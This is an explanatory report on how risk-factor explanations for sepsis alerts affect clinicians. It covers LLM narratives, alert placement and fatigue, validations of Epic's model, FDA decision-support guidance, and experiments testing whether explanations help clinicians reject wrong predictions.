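Chandrasekaran and colleagues generated narratives from the patient's SHAP values, clinical notes and a collection of medical knowledge. The narratives scored 0.807 on measures meant to reflect human judgement, compared with 0.558 for the SHAP output alone.

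*Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions* describes explanations that a small language model wrote without being given SHAP values. The model received the patient's data and the predicted risk of death, then wrote one set of explanations from a single prompt and another in four steps, which included checking the data against clinical guidelines. The researchers could compare both sets with SHAP for 14 patients, using automatic scoring and no clinicians.

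| Measure | Single prompt | Four steps |
|---|---|---|
| Use of guidelines (0 to 1) | 0.143 | 0.762 |
| Mentioned patient-specific data | 64.3% | 85.7% |
| Plausibility (0 to 1) | 0.671 | 0.700 |
| Overlap with the top three SHAP factors (0 to 1) | 0.171 | 0.077 |
| Agreed with the direction of the prediction | 92.9% | 78.6% |

The overlap is the number of shared factors divided by the number of different factors across both lists. If both lists have three factors and share one, it is 1/5, or 0.2, so even the single prompt shared less than one factor on average. The four-step narratives cited more guidelines and patient details but matched the model's reasons no better, and 3 of the 14 contradicted the direction of its prediction. With so few patients, the difference in overlap could be due to chance. A fluent paragraph can also hide gaps in the record, such as lactate, which was missing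 for 81.5% of the test patients after cleaning.

A narrative can also contain things that are not in the record. *T-FIX* (Havaldar, You and colleagues, 2025) scored language models' explanations on seven expert tasks, including sepsis prediction. On average, 76.8% of the claims were both based on the input and helpful in explaining the prediction. In one illustration, two models correctly predict sepsis, but one cites the patient's age of 37 and "visible distress" while the other cites a fever and a fast heart rate.

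The benchmark gives the second explanation a higher score because it matches clinical reasoning. But if a model relied on a patient being 37, the nurse needs to know that, and a narrative written to sound like good medicine would hide it. *Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing* (2025) found that some explanations sounded plausible but put too much weight on weak or irrelevant signals. The endocrinologist who reviewed them did not change any judgement as a result, but one expert and a handful of cases are little evidence that such text is harmless.

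A language model with access to Mrs Hale's notes could report that the surgeons gave the antibiotic to prevent infection, which SHAP cannot do. It could also write a convincing paragraph about sepsis after bowel surgery that never mentions the antibiotic. Software can catch the omission by comparing the inputs named in the paragraph with the top attributions, and show the plain list of attributions whenever an important input is missing or has the wrong direction.

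## Placing the explanation in the alert

Mrs Hale's hospital can choose the right factors and word them well, but her nurse may not read them if they appear while the nurse is drawing up a painkiller. The hospital also has to decide who sees the list and when, and consider how much time they are likely to have to read it.

### Four places for a factor list

The times in this table are assumptions to give a sense of scale, not measurements. A hospital can replace them with its own figures if its record system logs when staff open and close each window.

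| Place | Who sees it | When | Time available (assumed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interrupting pop-up | Whoever opens the chart | While trying to do something else | 5 to 10 seconds |
| Column in the patient list | Staff who have that list on screen | At handover, or when deciding whom to see next | 2 to 5 seconds per patient |
| Page behind a click | Anyone who clicks on the score | When already wondering about the patient | 30 to 60 seconds |
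| Message to a dedicated nurse | One nurse covering several wards | Soon after the score crosses the threshold | Several minutes |

A pop-up is hard to miss but often reaches the wrong person. One like Houston's would also interrupt a doctor from another team who only wanted to check Mrs Hale's allergies. Ten seconds would be enough for her own nurse to read "Intravenous antibiotic", but not to look up why the surgeons gave it.

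A column in the patient list has room for the risk score, a trend arrow and perhaps one factor. It helps a senior nurse notice that one patient's score has risen above the others on the ward, but it can't help anyone judge whether the rise is real. Staff see the column only when they open the list.

A page linked from the alert can show the full ranking, including the factors that lowered the score and the trends that clinicians often ask for. But the people who click are probably those who already doubt the alert, and a nurse who believes a false alert has little reason to look further. Clinicians who do open the page may still not read the factors, since staff at Johns Hopkins tended to neglect the inputs that the system had marked as important.

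A dedicated nurse has time to read the operation note and find that the antibiotic was preventive. *End user experience of a widely used artificial intelligence based sepsis system* (Owoyemi, Okpara and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research on a system that sent alerts to specially trained nurses, who then contacted the doctors. This took some pressure off the doctors, but the nurses struggled to discuss alerts when they couldn't say which factors had triggered them. A factor list may therefore be most useful when the nurse contacts the doctor. However, the extra nurse adds to the cost and doesn't know the patient.

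### What clinicians ask for

*Desired Characteristics of a Clinical Decision Support System for Early Sepsis Recognition* gives the clearest account of where clinicians want a sepsis warning. The researchers interviewed six bedside nurses, five physicians and four nurse practitioners or physician assistants at the University of Pennsylvania Health System. Each participant first worked through two invented cases, one about a patient who plainly met the criteria for sepsis and the other about a sicker patient who could have had any of several illnesses.

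The participants agreed that an alert should be unobtrusive. They suggested putting it in the summary tab, among the chart advisories, or as a flag beside the worrying laboratory value. They disliked "hard stops", which block the rest of the record until the user responds. One described dismissing sepsis pop-ups many times "just to get it off the screen". However, a nurse who argued for a gentler design still wanted the alert to appear once, ask for a reason and then go away for a while. Such an alert would still interrupt the user, so some participants may have objected more to repetition than to pop-ups.

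Like clinicians in the other interviews, these participants wanted to see trends and the variables behind the prediction. Prescribers also wanted to see past antibiotics, earlier culture results and conditions that weaken the immune system, which help them choose a drug. Nurses were more interested in information that would support a call to the doctor. Some thought the alert should go to the person who writes the orders, who on a night shift may never see the patient unless a nurse calls. Participants in every role suggested aiming alerts at units where sepsis is less common, and one named surgery, which would include Mrs Hale's ward.

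All 15 participants had less than ten years of hospital experience, so the findings may not apply to senior staff. Choosing quiet alerts because clinicians prefer them also risks some alerts going unnoticed. Interviews are unlikely to reveal this, because clinicians complain about pop-ups that annoy them but not about flags they never noticed.

### What clinicians say after receiving alerts

Ginestra, Giannini and colleagues (2019), in *Clinician Perception of a Machine Learning-Based Early Warning System*, surveyed staff about real alerts at a Philadelphia teaching hospital. The system predicted severe sepsis and septic shock in patients outside intensive care, and it triggered 362 alerts in six weeks. Within six hours of each alert, the researchers sent a survey to a nurse and a provider (a clinician responsible for treatment decisions).

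| | Nurses | Providers |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the first survey | 180 (50%) | 107 (30%) |
| Thought sepsis was present at the time of the alert | 13% | 40% |
| Identified new clinical findings after responding | 24% | 13% |
| Did not change their view of the patient's sepsis risk | 55% | 62% |
| Said the alert changed management | 30% | 9% |
| Found the alert helpful at six hours | 42% | 16% |

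Many providers already suspected sepsis, which may be why so few found the alert helpful. A list of factors would have added little for them, since a doctor who suspects sepsis has usually seen the lactate. It might have helped the nurses more, because they were less likely to suspect sepsis and more likely to act on the alert. The survey covered only one alert design, so it can't show whether adding or changing the reasons would have improved these ratings. The nurses and providers who replied may also have been describing different patients.

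Owoyemi and colleagues interviewed five nurses and five resident doctors in Chicago who used version 1 of Epic's sepsis model. All five who saw its alerts once a day or less viewed the system positively, compared with one of the five who saw them several times a day. Users liked the color coding and the option to order tests from the alert. They disliked the crowded layout, the lack of trends and the unclear reasons for each alert.

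They also could not reopen an alert after closing it. If Mrs Hale's nurse closed an alert like this to look at the chart, she would no longer have the reasons in front of her when she rang the surgeon. A hospital could avoid this by saving each alert's factor list to the chart, with the time and the risk score.

The Chicago clinicians found the system counterproductive for patients who had had surgery, because it predictably produced sepsis alerts for them. They preferred alerts at their workstations to alerts in patients' rooms, and found them especially disruptive on the wheeled computers that staff use during emergencies. They dismissed alerts that conflicted with their own assessment, arrived during urgent work, or concerned patients whom they were not treating or whom the team was already evaluating for sepsis. Better explanations might change how clinicians respond to alerts that conflict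 with their assessment, but the other dismissals depend on when the alert appears and who receives it.

A narrower message was better received in one emergency department. *Design and Implementation of a Real-time Monitoring Platform for Optimal Sepsis Care* describes a system that paged the attending physician when a monitored patient lacked a blood culture, an antibiotic or a lactate measurement. The system sent 371 pages during a 35-day pilot, or 0.79 per shift, and 87% of the 70 survey responses described them as helpful or better. After feedback, the team made it easier to identify the patient, corrected the routing and removed reminders about low blood pressure, because the bedside monitors already had an alarm for that.

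The reason for each page was the missing step, which the physician could verify in the chart within seconds. Mrs Hale's nurse can't check in the same way whether 8 points for an antibiotic is reasonable. The low number of pages probably also helped, and the survey can't separate the two effects.

### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is the decline in attention to alerts as the number of alerts and the share that are false increase. At the 14.5% PPV from the Boston hospitals, about 85% of alerts are false, so a nurse who dismissed every alert unread would usually be right. Each false alert gives her more reason to expect the next to be false.

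Hospitals often measure fatigue by the override rate, the share of alerts that staff close without acting. The overall rate can mislead, because at this PPV even a nurse with perfect judgement would override 85% of alerts. Hospitals should calculate the rate separately for patients with and without sepsis. If staff override 85% of alerts in both groups, they are probably not using the information in the alert. If they override 95% of the false alerts and 25% of the true ones, they can tell the two apart. Some overrides of true alerts are reasonable, for example when the patient is already receiving treatment.

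*Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* asked doctors in training about a sepsis alert and a separate "sepsis advisor" tool. Of 80 respondents, 18 found the alert helpful and 33 found the advisor helpful. The 67 who found at least one of the tools unhelpful gave these reasons most often:

- The tools often triggered alerts for patients who clearly did not have sepsis (74.6%).
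- Septic patients already had appropriate orders, so the alert was redundant (68.7%).
- There were too many alerts (67.2%).
- The alert appeared when they opened the chart, which disrupted their work (50.7%).

Repeat alerts add to the volume. *Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening* reported 895 alerts for 406 patients in a children's intensive care unit over three months, and 54% of the alerts were repeats. A year later, the same unit had 925 alerts for 140 patients.

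Silencing further alerts for some hours after the first one removes many of these repeats. Wong and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence for version 2 of Epic's model, and the number of alerts fell substantially. The PPV remained low, because silencing doesn't make the model more accurate. And if Mrs Hale developed an infection three hours after a false alert, it would not trigger another alert until the silence ended. A hospital could reduce this risk by ending the silence early if the score jumps or a new factor reaches the top of the list.

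A change in the patient population can also increase the number of alerts. The University of Michigan paused its Epic sepsis alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, because nurses reported too many alerts and growing fatigue, according to EHRIntelligence. Severe COVID-19 causes fever and fast breathing, so a factor list could have been clinically accurate for many of these patients without helping nurses decide what to do.

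### Epic's sepsis model since 2021

Version 1 of the Epic model was in use at hundreds of US hospitals when Wong, Otles and colleagues published a critical validation in 2021. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* reports that, across the 38,455 hospital stays in their study, the model had an AUROC of 0.63, a sensitivity of 33%, a specificity of 83% and a PPV of 12%. By these figures, nearly one stay in five had an alert, while two-thirds of sepsis cases had none in time. That PPV was not unusual, since Ostermayer and colleagues cite values from 5.8% to 54% for sepsis alerts in emergency departments.

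Wong and colleagues suggest that version 1 performed poorly partly because it used antibiotics as inputs and because its outcome labels did not reflect clinical criteria. The table shows how the two versions performed.

| Validation | Version | AUROC | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 study, per hospital stay | 1 | 0.63 | 12% |
| Wong and colleagues, four health systems, per stay | 1 | 0.65 to 0.84 | 7% to 14% |
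| Wong and colleagues, same systems, per stay | 2 | 0.82 to 0.92 | 13% to 26% |
| Tuttle and colleagues, per stay | 2 | 0.86 | 14.5% |
| Tuttle and colleagues, per prediction | 2 | 0.62 | about 4% |

Wong and colleagues compared versions 1 and 2 at thresholds that caught 60% of sepsis cases, and version 2 did better at every site. They also measured version 2's accuracy before the first antibiotic, lactate or culture order. Version 1 had done no better than chance on this test in Kamran and colleagues' study, but version 2's AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Among the cases it caught, the median warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that order, depending on the site. This is good evidence that version 2 does more than follow clinicians' suspicions, although its live alerts may have prompted some of the cultures and antibiotics that later counted as evidence of sepsis.

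At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases met the criteria within the first hour, before a blood count was available. Epic advises hospitals to disregard the score during that period, so these patients got no usable warning. In August 2025, Epic counted more than 100 organizations still using version 1 and 95 using version 2.

The validations also support showing the score in a column of the patient list rather than in an interrupting pop-up. Wong and colleagues found 21 to 35 high scores for every one followed by sepsis within 12 hours, but only 4 to 8 for every one followed by sepsis at any later point in the stay. They suggest that the longer view could be useful for adding patients to a watchlist. A column suits this use because it can show which patients need closer attention over several days. A pop-up implies that the nurse should act now, and a high score is much less often followed by sepsis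 that soon.

### Minutes per true case

If a clinician takes one minute to read an alert, glance at the chart and decide, the time spent on alerts per true case is one minute divided by the PPV.

| Situation | PPV | Minutes per true case |
|---|---|---|
| A system in which 38% of alerts are true | 38% | 2.6 |
| Version 2 in Oregon, per stay | 26% | 3.8 |
| Version 2 in Boston, per stay | 14.5% | 6.9 |
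| Version 1 in the 2021 study, per stay | 12% | 8.3 |
| Version 2, sepsis within 12 hours, best of four systems | about 5% | 21 |
| Version 2, sepsis within 12 hours, worst of four systems | about 3% | 35 |

The 12-hour figures count every high score, including repeats for the same patient, so they overestimate the time spent at a hospital that silences repeats.

Eight minutes is not much time to spend finding a case of sepsis, given that 7% to 12% of the patients with sepsis in Wong and colleagues' study died in hospital. At one minute each, the 4,480 alerts in Boston would have taken about 75 hours of staff time across nearly 32,000 stays. This calculation leaves out bedside visits and the effects staff complain about most, which are interruptions to other work and reduced attention to later alerts. If each alert led to a ten-minute assessment, staff would spend 83 minutes on assessments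 per true case at a PPV of 12%.

A factor list saves time if it lets the nurse dismiss enough false alerts without the one-minute check. Suppose the list takes 15 seconds to read. At a PPV of 12% there are 8.3 alerts per true case, so reading the lists takes 125 seconds. To recover that time, she has to dismiss 2.1 of the 7.3 false alerts, or 28%. At a PPV of 38%, she would have to dismiss 40% of the false alerts. The list therefore saves time more easily when the PPV is lower, but only if she doesn't dismiss true alerts too.

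If nurses have to click to see the list, only those who open it spend the 15 seconds. A short pop-up with a link therefore makes sense when most alerts are easy to judge without the list. It works badly when an alert looks convincing but is wrong, like Mrs Hale's, because the nurse may see no need to click. If a recent treatment is among the top factors, a reasonable compromise is to show it in the alert and leave the other factors on the linked page.

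The surveys and interviews record what clinicians think about placement, but not how often they open the reasons or how long they read them. A hospital can measure both by randomly assigning each patient's alerts to show the list directly or behind a click, then logging openings, reading times and replies. To detect a rise in openings from 20% to 30%, it would need roughly 300 alerts in each group, and more if many came from the same patients or nurses.

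### What US rules expect a clinician to be able to review

US device law also considers whether a clinician can check the software's reasoning. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the Food and Drug Administration, explains how the agency interprets the exclusion. The current version, issued on January 29, replaced one from earlier that month.

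Software must meet four criteria to qualify. According to the law firm Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software*, the fourth is that the software must enable health professionals to independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on those recommendations to diagnose or treat a patient.

A list of three factors would cover only part of what FDA wants clinicians to have. CITI Program, a research-training provider, says that FDA recommends a plain-language account of the following:

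- the intended users and patients;
- the inputs, how the software obtains them and how good the data need to be;
- how the developers built and validated the algorithm, and on what data;
- the known limitations.

The output should also give context for the individual patient, such as missing or unusual inputs. An analysis in the National Law Review describes this as showing what is known and unknown about the patient. For Mrs Hale, the alert could state that the model's inputs do not include the reason she received the antibiotic.

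Time pressure can rule out the exemption, however complete the explanation is. FDA considers that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions generally fails the fourth criterion because clinicians lack time to review the basis for its recommendations. The 2022 guidance put this limit under the third criterion, and some readers took its removal from there as a relaxation. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that FDA's overall approach has not changed and that the agency still hasn't defined "time-critical". FDA will also consider how automated the software is, according to the National Law Review.

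The consultancy Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* quotes an FDA example in which software that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours is still a device. By the same reasoning, a warning about sepsis in the next few hours would probably be a device too, whatever factors it lists. FDA has already authorized one sepsis risk tool, the Sepsis ImmunoScore, which uses 22 clinical measurements. Mr Osei's readmission score may have a better chance of exemption, because his team has hours or days to review it.

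A separate federal rule required developers of certified health-record software to disclose standard facts, called source attributes, about the predictive tools they supply, and to manage the tools' risks. Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) reports that the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology removed both requirements in a final rule published on October 28, 2026. The change takes effect on December 28, 2026. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) notes that developers may still have obligations under customer contracts, FDA requirements and nondiscrimination laws.

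The source attributes described a tool in general, not the reasons for one patient's score, so removing them does not remove factor lists from anyone's screen. But to interpret those lists, hospitals need general facts, including which inputs the model uses and how well it performed on patients like theirs. Hospitals that want this information after December will have to ask for it in their contracts.

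## Testing whether clinicians catch wrong predictions

Mrs Hale's hospital now has an alert with a short factor list. Before launch, the hospital can use past patients' cases to test whether the list helps nurses and doctors when the score is wrong. The test therefore has to include some wrong predictions.

### The design of the test

Clinicians judge a mixture of right and wrong predictions, some with the factor list and some without it. Researchers then compare each decision with the patient's actual condition. The decisions fall into four groups, based on whether the prediction was right and whether the list was shown.

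For a fair comparison, senior doctors should establish the truth from the complete record, including culture results that arrived after the alert, without seeing the model's score. Each patient should appear with the list for half of the clinicians and without it for the other half, so that difficult patients are not concentrated in one condition. No clinician should see the same patient twice. The wrong predictions should include both missed cases and false alarms, and some should be confounded like Mrs Hale's. Having clinicians make some decisions without a prediction would also show whether the model helps.

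Suppose the hospital runs this test with 100 predictions in each condition, 70 right and 30 wrong. The results are invented.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and factor list |
|---|---|---|
| Right predictions followed (of 70) | 50 | 60 |
| Wrong predictions followed (of 30) | 12 | 20 |
| All predictions followed | 62 | 80 |
| Wrong predictions rejected | 18 | 10 |
| Correct decisions | 68 | 70 |

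A correct decision means following a right prediction or rejecting a wrong one, so clinicians made 50 + 18 = 68 correct decisions without the list and 60 + 10 = 70 with it. Acceptance rose much more, from 62 to 80, so measuring acceptance alone would make the list look more helpful than it was. Under-reliance fell, because clinicians rejected 10 right predictions instead of 20, but over-reliance grew, because they accepted 20 wrong predictions instead of 12. Clinicians with the list did no better than someone who followed every prediction without reading it, who would also make 70 correct decisions.

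Discernment is the ability to treat right and wrong predictions differently. One way to measure it is to subtract the share of wrong predictions that clinicians follow from the share of right predictions they follow. Without the list, clinicians followed 71% of right predictions and 40% of wrong ones, a gap of 31 percentage points. With the list, they followed 86% and 67%, a gap of 19 points. The list made clinicians more likely to follow predictions overall but less able to tell right ones from wrong ones.

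Whether the small gain in correct decisions is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If following a wrong prediction does twice as much harm as rejecting a right one, total harm rises from 44 units (12 × 2 + 20) to 50 (20 × 2 + 10).

The gain also depends on the share of predictions that are right. In Boston, only 14.5% of version 2's alerts were for patients with sepsis. If clinicians followed true and false alerts at the same rates as in the table, the list would lower correct decisions from 62 to 41 per 100 alerts. It would do more good than harm only where at least 65% of the predictions were right. Clinicians would probably grow more sceptical if most alerts were false, which is a reason to test with a realistic mixture of right and wrong predictions, or at least to report results for each separately.

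Such a test needs many wrong predictions. To detect a fall in the rejection rate from 60% to 33%, as in the example, researchers would need about 50 decisions on wrong predictions in each condition, assuming the decisions are independent and the researchers accept a one-in-five chance of missing the effect. Detecting a fall from 60% to 50% would take nearly 400 in each condition.

### Weight of advice

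Many experiments record how far a clinician moves towards the model, instead of whether the clinician accepted or rejected it. The usual measure is the weight of advice:

WOA = (F − I) / (A − I)

Here I is the clinician's initial estimate, A is the advice, and F is the final estimate. If Mrs Hale's nurse first puts the chance of sepsis at 10%, sees a model estimate of 40%, and settles on 25%, the weight of advice is (25 − 10) / (40 − 10), or 0.5. A value of 0 means she ignored the model, and 1 means she adopted its estimate.

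The formula is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, and its result can be very large when the two nearly agree. Some researchers take absolute values of the numerator and denominator, which hides the direction of the change. If the nurse lowered her estimate to 5% because she distrusted the model, the original formula would give −0.17, but the absolute version would give +0.17, as if she had moved towards the advice.

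Weight of advice also ignores whether the prediction was right. The nurse's 0.5 is an improvement if Mrs Hale has sepsis and a mistake if she does not. To test whether clinicians can tell right predictions from wrong ones, researchers have to report the weight of advice separately for each, and look for a high value when the prediction is right and a low one when it is wrong.

Asking clinicians for a first estimate also changes the task. A nurse in the experiment has to form an opinion before seeing the score, but on the ward, a pop-up may appear before she has thought about sepsis. The experiment could therefore make clinicians seem to rely less on the score than they would in practice.

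### Experiments that measured acceptance

The clearest evidence that explanations increase acceptance comes from Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking*. They recruited 31 health workers online and analysed 28, including 20 nurses and 5 doctors. For each of two patients, participants read the past diagnoses and estimated, from 0 to 100%, the chance that the patient would soon have a heart attack. They then saw a neural network's prediction. For one patient, the prediction came with an explanation highlighting the past conditions that had mattered most, and for the other it came alone. The researchers randomised the order.

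The median weight of advice was 0.31 with the explanation and 0 without it. The prediction was always "heart attack", which counted as 100%, so a participant who started at 40% and gave the prediction a weight of 0.31 would end at about 59%. Without the explanation, at least half of the participants did not change their estimates. Yet participants did not report more trust in the system that gave explanations, and many disliked the explanation. One doctor said it took "a lot of time to interpret and synthesise".

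Panigutti and colleagues included only patients whose heart attack the network had correctly predicted, partly to keep the model's accuracy from complicating the comparison, and left wrong suggestions to future work. The result therefore shows that an explanation can persuade people who would otherwise ignore good advice, but the same explanation might have persuaded them just as much if the prediction had been wrong.

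*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) is a larger experiment with the same limitation. It tested 63 surgeons and physicians who had experience prescribing blood products before surgery. They made decisions before and after seeing a recommendation that gave the result alone, with SHAP values, or with a clinical explanation. Each form had six written cases, and the researchers balanced the order. Clinicians accepted the recommendation more readily with the clinical explanation than with either other form. Those who accepted more also tended to report more trust and satisfaction.

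The abstract does not mention wrong recommendations, and the main outcome it reports is acceptance. The finding is useful to a designer who already knows the advice is good. If an alert is usually false, a more persuasive explanation could be worse than a plain one.

Two experiments on sepsis treatment have a deeper problem because nobody knows the right treatment. Doctors disagree about how much fluid and vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure) to give a patient with sepsis. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, the dosing experiment described earlier, gave 86 doctors 16 patient cases each under four conditions: no advice, the doses other doctors had chosen, a model's doses, and a model's doses with a list of important features.

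On average, doctors who saw the model's doses changed the fluid rate by 90 ml per hour compared with doctors who had no advice, and those who also saw the features changed it by 85 ml per hour. The vasopressor results were equally close, and doctors took about 80 seconds per case in every condition. Showing the features had no measurable effect beyond that of the advice. This differs from Panigutti and colleagues' result. One possible reason, which the researchers suggest, is that the advice alone had already moved the doctors' doses, leaving less room for an explanation to change them. Another is that doctors making repetitive choices soon settled on a rule about whether to use the explanation.

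There was no agreed dose, so the researchers could not score any recommendation as right or wrong, and they included no deliberately bad ones. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025) summarize another study of sepsis treatment advice, by Sivaraman and colleagues (2023), as finding that SHAP explanations usually increased clinicians' confidence in the system. Confidence is an even less direct measure than acceptance of whether clinicians can tell good advice from bad, because a clinician can feel more confident and make the same decision.

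### Experiments that included wrong advice

Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, came closest to the full test. They studied CORONET, a tool that helps staff decide whether to admit patients with both cancer and COVID-19. It gives a score from 0 to 3 and recommends discharge below 1. Twenty-three professionals, mostly doctors, each judged ten invented patients. They saw the recommendation and score for every patient, and for the last five they also saw a SHAP bar chart and a plot showing where the patient fell among those used to build the model.

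In each half, the tool wrongly recommended sending one patient home. "Daniel" had kidney trouble caused by the rapid breakdown of tumour cells after chemotherapy. "Christine" needed admission because of her recent chemotherapy. The tool considers only how severe the COVID-19 is, so it could not detect either problem.

| | Daniel (score only) | Christine (score and explanation) |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the wrong advice | 15 of 23 | 11 of 23 |
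| Correctly chose admission | 8 of 23 | 12 of 23 |

This is only weak evidence in favour of the explanation, because it rests on four people and two different patients. Christine's problem may have been easier to spot. Wysocki and colleagues judged the cases equally difficult, but everyone saw them in the same order, so they had more practice by the time they reached her. Participants agreed with the tool nearly nine times in ten when it was right, so they were more sceptical of its wrong recommendations, but not sceptical enough to protect either patient reliably.

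The clinicians' decision times suggest how the explanation might do harm. When clinicians agreed with the tool, the median time per case was 48 seconds with the score alone and 38 seconds with the explanation. When they disagreed, it was 61 seconds with the score alone and 84 seconds with the explanation, though this difference could be due to chance. The explanation may have reassured clinicians who already agreed, so that they checked less. But Wysocki and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians may also have sped up because they had learned the layout or were losing interest.

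Bergomi and colleagues used far more wrong predictions in a study at a hospital in Pavia, Italy. Five infectious disease specialists and five emergency doctors each judged ten real COVID-19 patients. Models had predicted whether each patient needed admission, and five of the ten predictions each doctor saw were wrong. The doctors saw three explanations for every patient: a SHAP chart, a small decision tree fitted around that patient (AraucanaXAI), and a Bayesian network, which models how the inputs depend on one another. The doctors knew that some predictions were wrong.

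The doctors agreed with 86% of the predictions on average. Orłowska (2024) reports in the thesis behind the study, *A mixed-methods investigation of clinician attitudes towards explainable AI*, that one doctor agreed with 70%, four with 80%, three with 90% and two with all of them. In 100 decisions, the doctors therefore rejected 14 predictions. Even if all 14 had been wrong, the doctors would still have accepted 36 of the 50 wrong predictions, or 72%.

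This result has three limitations. A prediction counted as wrong if it differed from what the hospital had done with that patient during the pandemic, a decision a doctor could reasonably disagree with. The two doctors who thought aloud while working seemed to find the wrongly predicted cases harder, so many of those cases may have been borderline. All the doctors saw explanations for every patient, so we can't tell whether they would have accepted fewer wrong predictions without them. The study is good evidence that explanations did not prevent over-reliance, but weak evidence that they caused it.

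Doctors did much better in a simulation in London. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, put 38 intensive care doctors in a mock ward with a mannequin, a working monitor and an experimenter playing the nurse. Each doctor examined six patients with sepsis, chose doses of fluid and vasopressor, and then saw doses that supposedly came from a model but had been invented by the researchers. Four of the six recommendations were safe and two were unsafe (extreme overdoses or underdoses). The screen also showed four kinds of explanation, including the five most important features.

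When asked whether they would stop a machine from giving the recommended dose, the doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe doses and 29% of the safe ones. The 92% in the paper's abstract also counts doctors who asked for a second opinion. The 54-point gap between unsafe and safe doses shows much better discernment than in the other experiments. But the unsafe doses were deliberately extreme, which Festor and colleagues acknowledge could overestimate how often doctors would stop bad advice. A mistaken sepsis score of 41 for a patient recovering from surgery is less obvious than these doses.

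The doctors also had plenty of time and made their own plan first. Even so, the unsafe advice may have influenced some doctors who rejected it. The weight of advice did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe recommendations. Average vasopressor doses shifted by 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice and by 0.01 after safe advice, partly because the unsafe doses were further from the doctors' own.

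Nothing suggests that the explanations were responsible for the doctors' success. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) analysed where 19 of these doctors looked. They looked at the model's screen more when the advice was unsafe, with about 960 fixations (moments when the eye rests on one spot) compared with about 700. Almost all of the extra fixations were on the recommended dose. Each explanation received an average of 94 fixations in unsafe cases and 75 in safe ones, a difference too small to distinguish from chance with so few doctors. The doctors also did not look back at the chart or monitor significantly more. The simplest reading is that they saw a dose that was obviously too high or too low and rejected it without asking why the model had chosen it.

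Other studies also provide little evidence that explanations protect people from bad advice. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes an earlier experiment with a tool for choosing psychiatric drugs, in which explanations did not protect clinicians from intentionally poor recommendations. Festor and colleagues cite image-based experiments in which explanations did not help physicians identify biased models.

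| Study | Wrong advice included? | Comparison without an explanation? | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panigutti and colleagues | No | Yes | Acceptance |
| *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* | Not mentioned in its abstract | Yes | Acceptance |
| *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* | No, and no agreed right answer | Yes | Influence on doses |
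| Wysocki and colleagues | Two of ten cases | Yes, but with different patients | Discernment, weakly |
| Bergomi and colleagues | Half of the cases | No | Over-reliance, but not its cause |
| Festor and colleagues | A third of the cases | No | Discernment for extreme doses |

Only Wysocki and colleagues tested wrong predictions both with and without explanations, and they used just one wrong prediction in each condition. The two 2025 experiments that included wrong advice showed explanations to every participant. The most relevant 2026 studies, Brown and colleagues' comparison of explanation types and the Australian interviews about conflicting lists, used only correct predictions. So none of these experiments measures how a factor list affects clinicians' ability to reject a wrong risk score.

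### Why a list might not expose a mistake

The list of features may look just as sensible when the prediction is wrong. Many of the cardiology staff interviewed by Haas and colleagues liked SHAP because it matched their clinical experience, but a list of familiar warning signs will usually do that whether or not the patient has the condition. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* cites a non-clinical experiment in which people moved further towards advice when it came with an explanation, but good explanations had no more effect than poor ones. Being given a reason may have reassured people more than the content of the reason did.

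Judging by plausibility can also lead clinicians to reject good advice. Several of the 86 intensive care doctors complained that the features shown did not make physiological sense. Some may have been right, but a model can be useful because it has found a pattern that doctors do not normally see. A clinician who accepts only familiar reasons will reject correct predictions based on such patterns, and will still accept wrong predictions when the reasons look familiar.

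Lack of time is another possible explanation, and it fits what clinicians say about their work, but it cannot be the whole explanation. In the think-aloud sessions in Pavia, both doctors spent an average of 17 seconds on each SHAP chart, which leaves little time to check the factors against a patient's notes. But the London doctors had no time pressure and averaged more than five minutes per patient, and they still paid little extra attention to the explanations when the advice was unsafe. One of the Pavia doctors spent longer looking at the patient's details when the prediction was wrong, but still agreed with nine of the ten predictions.

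The most basic difficulty is that a factor list contains little independent evidence. Mrs Hale's lactate and breathing rate are already in her chart, and the list only shows how much each contributed to the model's prediction. If the model's prediction from those values is wrong, a second lactate test or a doctor's examination could reveal the mistake, but repeating the values does not.

Without recruiting anyone, a hospital can measure how well its factor lists could distinguish true alerts from false ones. Suppose it collects 1,000 past alerts, 145 of them for patients with sepsis, and counts how often a treatment appears among the top three factors. The table uses invented counts, and its last column shows the PPV for each kind of list.

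| | True alerts | False alerts | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment in the top three | 15 | 342 | 4% |
| No treatment in the top three | 130 | 513 | 20% |

The list would be informative here because a treatment appears on it in 40% of false alerts but only about 10% of true ones. A nurse who saw an antibiotic on the list would have good reason to doubt the alert. If treatments appeared in 30% of both groups, the PPV would be 14.5% with or without one on the list, so that feature alone would not help the nurse judge the alert.

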